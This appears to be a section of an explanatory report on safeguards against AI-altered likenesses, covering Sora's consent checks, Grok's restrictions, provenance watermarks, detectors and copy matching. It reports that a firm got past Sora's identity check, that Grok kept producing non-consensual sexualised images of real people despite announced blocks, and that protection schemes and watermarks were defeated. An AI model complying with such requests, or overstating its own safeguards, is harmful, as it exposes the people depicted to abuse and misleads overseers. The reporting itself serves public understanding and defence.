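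Famous people are easier to protect because a company can recognise their names and faces. OpenAI tried to block public figures in its video app Sora unless they had opted in, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). In the experiments by Kramer and colleagues, ChatGPT occasionally refused to draw a celebrity. A company could protect a private person this way only if it kept her face on file, which raises its own privacy problems.

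Sora came closer than most products to checking consent. A user recorded a short video of their own face and voice, which the app used to verify them and to create a "cameo", later renamed a "character". Only that user decided who else could put the character in a video, and they could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts. An optional setting restricted videos that made major changes to their appearance or put them in embarrassing situations.

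These controls match much of what Ana would want from her friend. She could allow one kind of use and refuse another, and she would know what her friend had made. However, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past the identity check within a day of the app's launch in autumn 2025.

OpenAI later let users animate photos of family and friends if the users declared that they had those people's consent. This is a much weaker safeguard, because anyone can tick a box without having consent. OpenAI tried to compensate with stricter filters for such videos, especially when they showed children, and with a watermark on every shared copy.

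In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app had alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026), but the company said it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power elsewhere (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026), so the closure is weak evidence about whether consent checks can work. The app and website closed on 26 April, with access for outside developers due to end on 24 September (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). The closure does show that a person's control over their likeness can depend on a product that its owner may drop within months.

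Since 17 November 2026, any user of Google's video tool, Google Vids, has been able to create a free talking avatar of themselves from a selfie and a short voice recording, according to gen-ai.news' *Anyone can create a personal avatar of themselves in Google Vids* (2026). A selfie doesn't prove that the person in it is the one using the app, so the protection depends on how well Google checks that they are the same person.

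### Did Grok's restrictions hold?

In the first of two restrictions on Grok in January, X limited the image tools to paying subscribers, who are in theory easier to identify because their card details are on file. Experts and victims quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that this would solve the problem.

On 14 January X announced the second step, the block on revealing clothing, which also covered paying users (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). DW reports that X also said it would block users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed the changes but objected that protection had again arrived after the abuse.

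Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They asked the chatbot to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often added that the person hadn't consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases.

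The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had altered the system.

When the reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. Other companies therefore already had filters that could block these requests, though the test doesn't show whether those filters would stop a more inventive user.

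A single test of a safeguard can mislead in either direction, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence that they work. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that on 20 January Grok refused a Euronews journalist's request for a sexual image and said that xAI had added blocks. Only a day earlier, AI Forensics had collected its mostly sexual sample of Grok conversations.

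The restrictions reduced the number of sexualised pictures appearing in public, and Reuters found that Grok's account on X no longer produced them on the same scale. But Fontana and colleagues still confirmed more than 1,500 successful requests in public conversations in February and March. In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos from Grok's image tool, some of them photorealistic images of famous women. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner had by then seen no evidence that the new limits worked (InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026)).

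The British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court in London to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, after the chatbot made sexualised images of her (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Such an order would at least make it harder for the company to weaken the filter again once public attention fades.

### Watermarks and signed records

Provenance marks can help people recognise a fake, but they can't prevent one. EU law now requires providers to add machine-readable marks. The two main kinds of mark fail in different ways.

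C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a record to the picture file. The record can name the tool that made the picture and list later edits, and a digital signature ties it to the picture's exact contents. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the two no longer match. The record is precise and hard to forge, but it is stored alongside the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it. Many platforms also discard it when they process an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a Sora video that carried such a record on eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-generated, and it put the notice in the description.

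Google's SynthID hides its mark in the pixels instead. Google trains two networks together, one to make small changes across the picture and the other to detect them, even after cropping or compression. This resembles protective noise, but watermarking is easier because the mark only has to be readable by a detector that Google trained for the purpose, whereas PhotoGuard has to disrupt someone else's model.

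A Google system initially flagged the altered arrest photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which is some evidence that invisible watermarks can survive posting. But this is one case, not a test, and only Google's own detector can check for the mark. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated six protection schemes, including protective noise and invisible research watermarks. SynthID wasn't among the six, so its resistance to a determined attacker is less clear.

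Even if a watermark survives, it shows only that an AI tool was used on the picture. Adobe's Open Eyes feature runs on a Google model, so a wedding photo with one corrected blink could have the same kind of watermark as an arrest photo with added tears. Viewers therefore can't rely on the watermark to tell a harmless edit from a deceptive one. A signed record that lists the edits would be more informative, if it reached the viewer.

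A missing mark is no evidence that a photo is real, because many freely available models don't add one. Providers can partly make up for lost marks by searching their own archives. OpenAI kept a reverse-image search that it said could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". Such a search only covers the company's own output, and only helps if the company is willing to run it.

### Can software detect a changed mouth?

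Detection software looks for statistical traces that image generators leave in pixels. Most tests use wholly generated faces, which have these traces throughout the picture. A picture with a changed expression is harder to detect because most of it may be a real photograph.

The closest evidence comes from *TGIF* (Mareen and colleagues, 2024), a set of about 75,000 pictures in which AI (Stable Diffusion or Adobe's Firefly) repainted one region. Software that locates forgeries could find the altered area when the rest of the photo was untouched, but failed when the model had redrawn the whole picture. Detectors of AI images could sometimes flag the redrawn pictures as fake, but couldn't show which part had changed. Both kinds of software failed after stronger compression.

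These pictures mostly showed everyday objects, so they are only indirect evidence about mouths. But general editors tend to redraw everything, and Tang and colleagues found that the big commercial ones leave small changes across the whole image. A detector might therefore correctly flag a friend's edited portrait without showing whether the friend had altered the smile or just brightened the room.

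Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 photos, of which 100 have a falsified expression, with software that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photos. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 real photos, so only about 15% of its warnings will be correct. A platform can't remove pictures automatically at that rate. The software can still help a journalist who already has a reason to doubt a particular picture.

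The best evidence that an expression was changed is often the original. In Levy Armstrong's case, the unaltered photo and her own video showed what had happened more clearly than any detector could. Keeping original files with their dates is therefore a useful precaution for anyone who expects to be a target, such as a candidate or an activist.

### Finding and removing copies

Once a harmful picture is public, matching software can find copies. It reduces each picture to its coarse pattern of light and dark and converts that pattern into a short fingerprint. Copies of a picture have nearly the same fingerprint even after compression, whereas the fingerprints of unrelated pictures differ in about half their digits.

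StopNCII, a service run by SWGfL, uses this approach for intimate images, including AI-generated ones. The victim's device calculates the fingerprint, so the picture never leaves the device. Participating platforms compare new uploads with the fingerprint and can remove matches, so the victim doesn't have to find and report each copy there. The service doesn't cover sites that don't take part. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned tech firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

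Fingerprint matching suits a single picture that many people repost. It suits expression synthesis less well, because a user can generate twenty new pictures of one person, each with a different pose and lighting and therefore a different fingerprint, so reporting one doesn't help find the other nineteen.

Fingerprint matching can also flag the real photo that a fake was made from. Tears on a cheek barely affect the coarse pattern of light and dark, so the altered arrest photo probably has almost the same fingerprint as the original. A platform that automatically removed every match for the fake might also remove the original, which was the best proof that the tears were false. Someone would have to check the matches before the platform removed them.

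Face matching can find newly generated pictures because it compares faces rather than whole pictures. YouTube offers creators a tool that looks for unauthorised AI versions of them, and TikTok was testing its own in July 2026 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). Creators review the matches and can report them. Users have to give the platform a scan of their face, and so far the tools are mainly for creators. They don't help a teenager whose classmates share a fake in a private chat.

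### On one's own computer or in the cloud

Many of these safeguards exist only because a company controls the user's access to the model. Running a model at home bypasses the company, which has both advantages and disadvantages for the person in the photo.

| | Model on the user's own computer | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's photo | Stays on that computer | Goes to the company, which may keep copies |
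| Refusal of abusive requests | Only if the user leaves the filters on | The company checks the photo, the request or the result |
| Provenance mark | Up to the user | Usually added by the company |
| Evidence after abuse | Files on one computer | Account details, payment data and logs |
| Protective noise | Can work if it was made for that model and survives handling | Older noise mostly fails; MIRAGE works until the filter changes |

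For a harmless edit, using a home computer is more considerate because it avoids the upload risks that the Spanish regulator lists. A cloud service is nearly as considerate only if it deletes the upload promptly and doesn't train on it, and Ana would have to trust the company on both points.

An abuser who runs a model locally has the same privacy, so nobody else can see or refuse the request. Nasery and colleagues found that MIRAGE gives no protection against editing on a local model, because there is no provider's filter for its noise to trigger. They combined that noise with PhotoGuard's to cover both hosted and local models. The early results were promising, but the team knew in advance which local model the attacker would use.

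Provider filters cover the most convincing fakes only if commercial editors make better pictures than freely downloadable ones. Nasery and colleagues focus on commercial editors partly because these produce much better pictures, but the difference is smaller for facial expressions. *PixelSmile*, which Hua and colleagues built on the freely downloadable editor Qwen-Image-Edit, roughly matched the best commercial editors on basic expressions. Someone can therefore make a fairly convincing picture of a neighbour sobbing on their own computer, where no provider can refuse the request.
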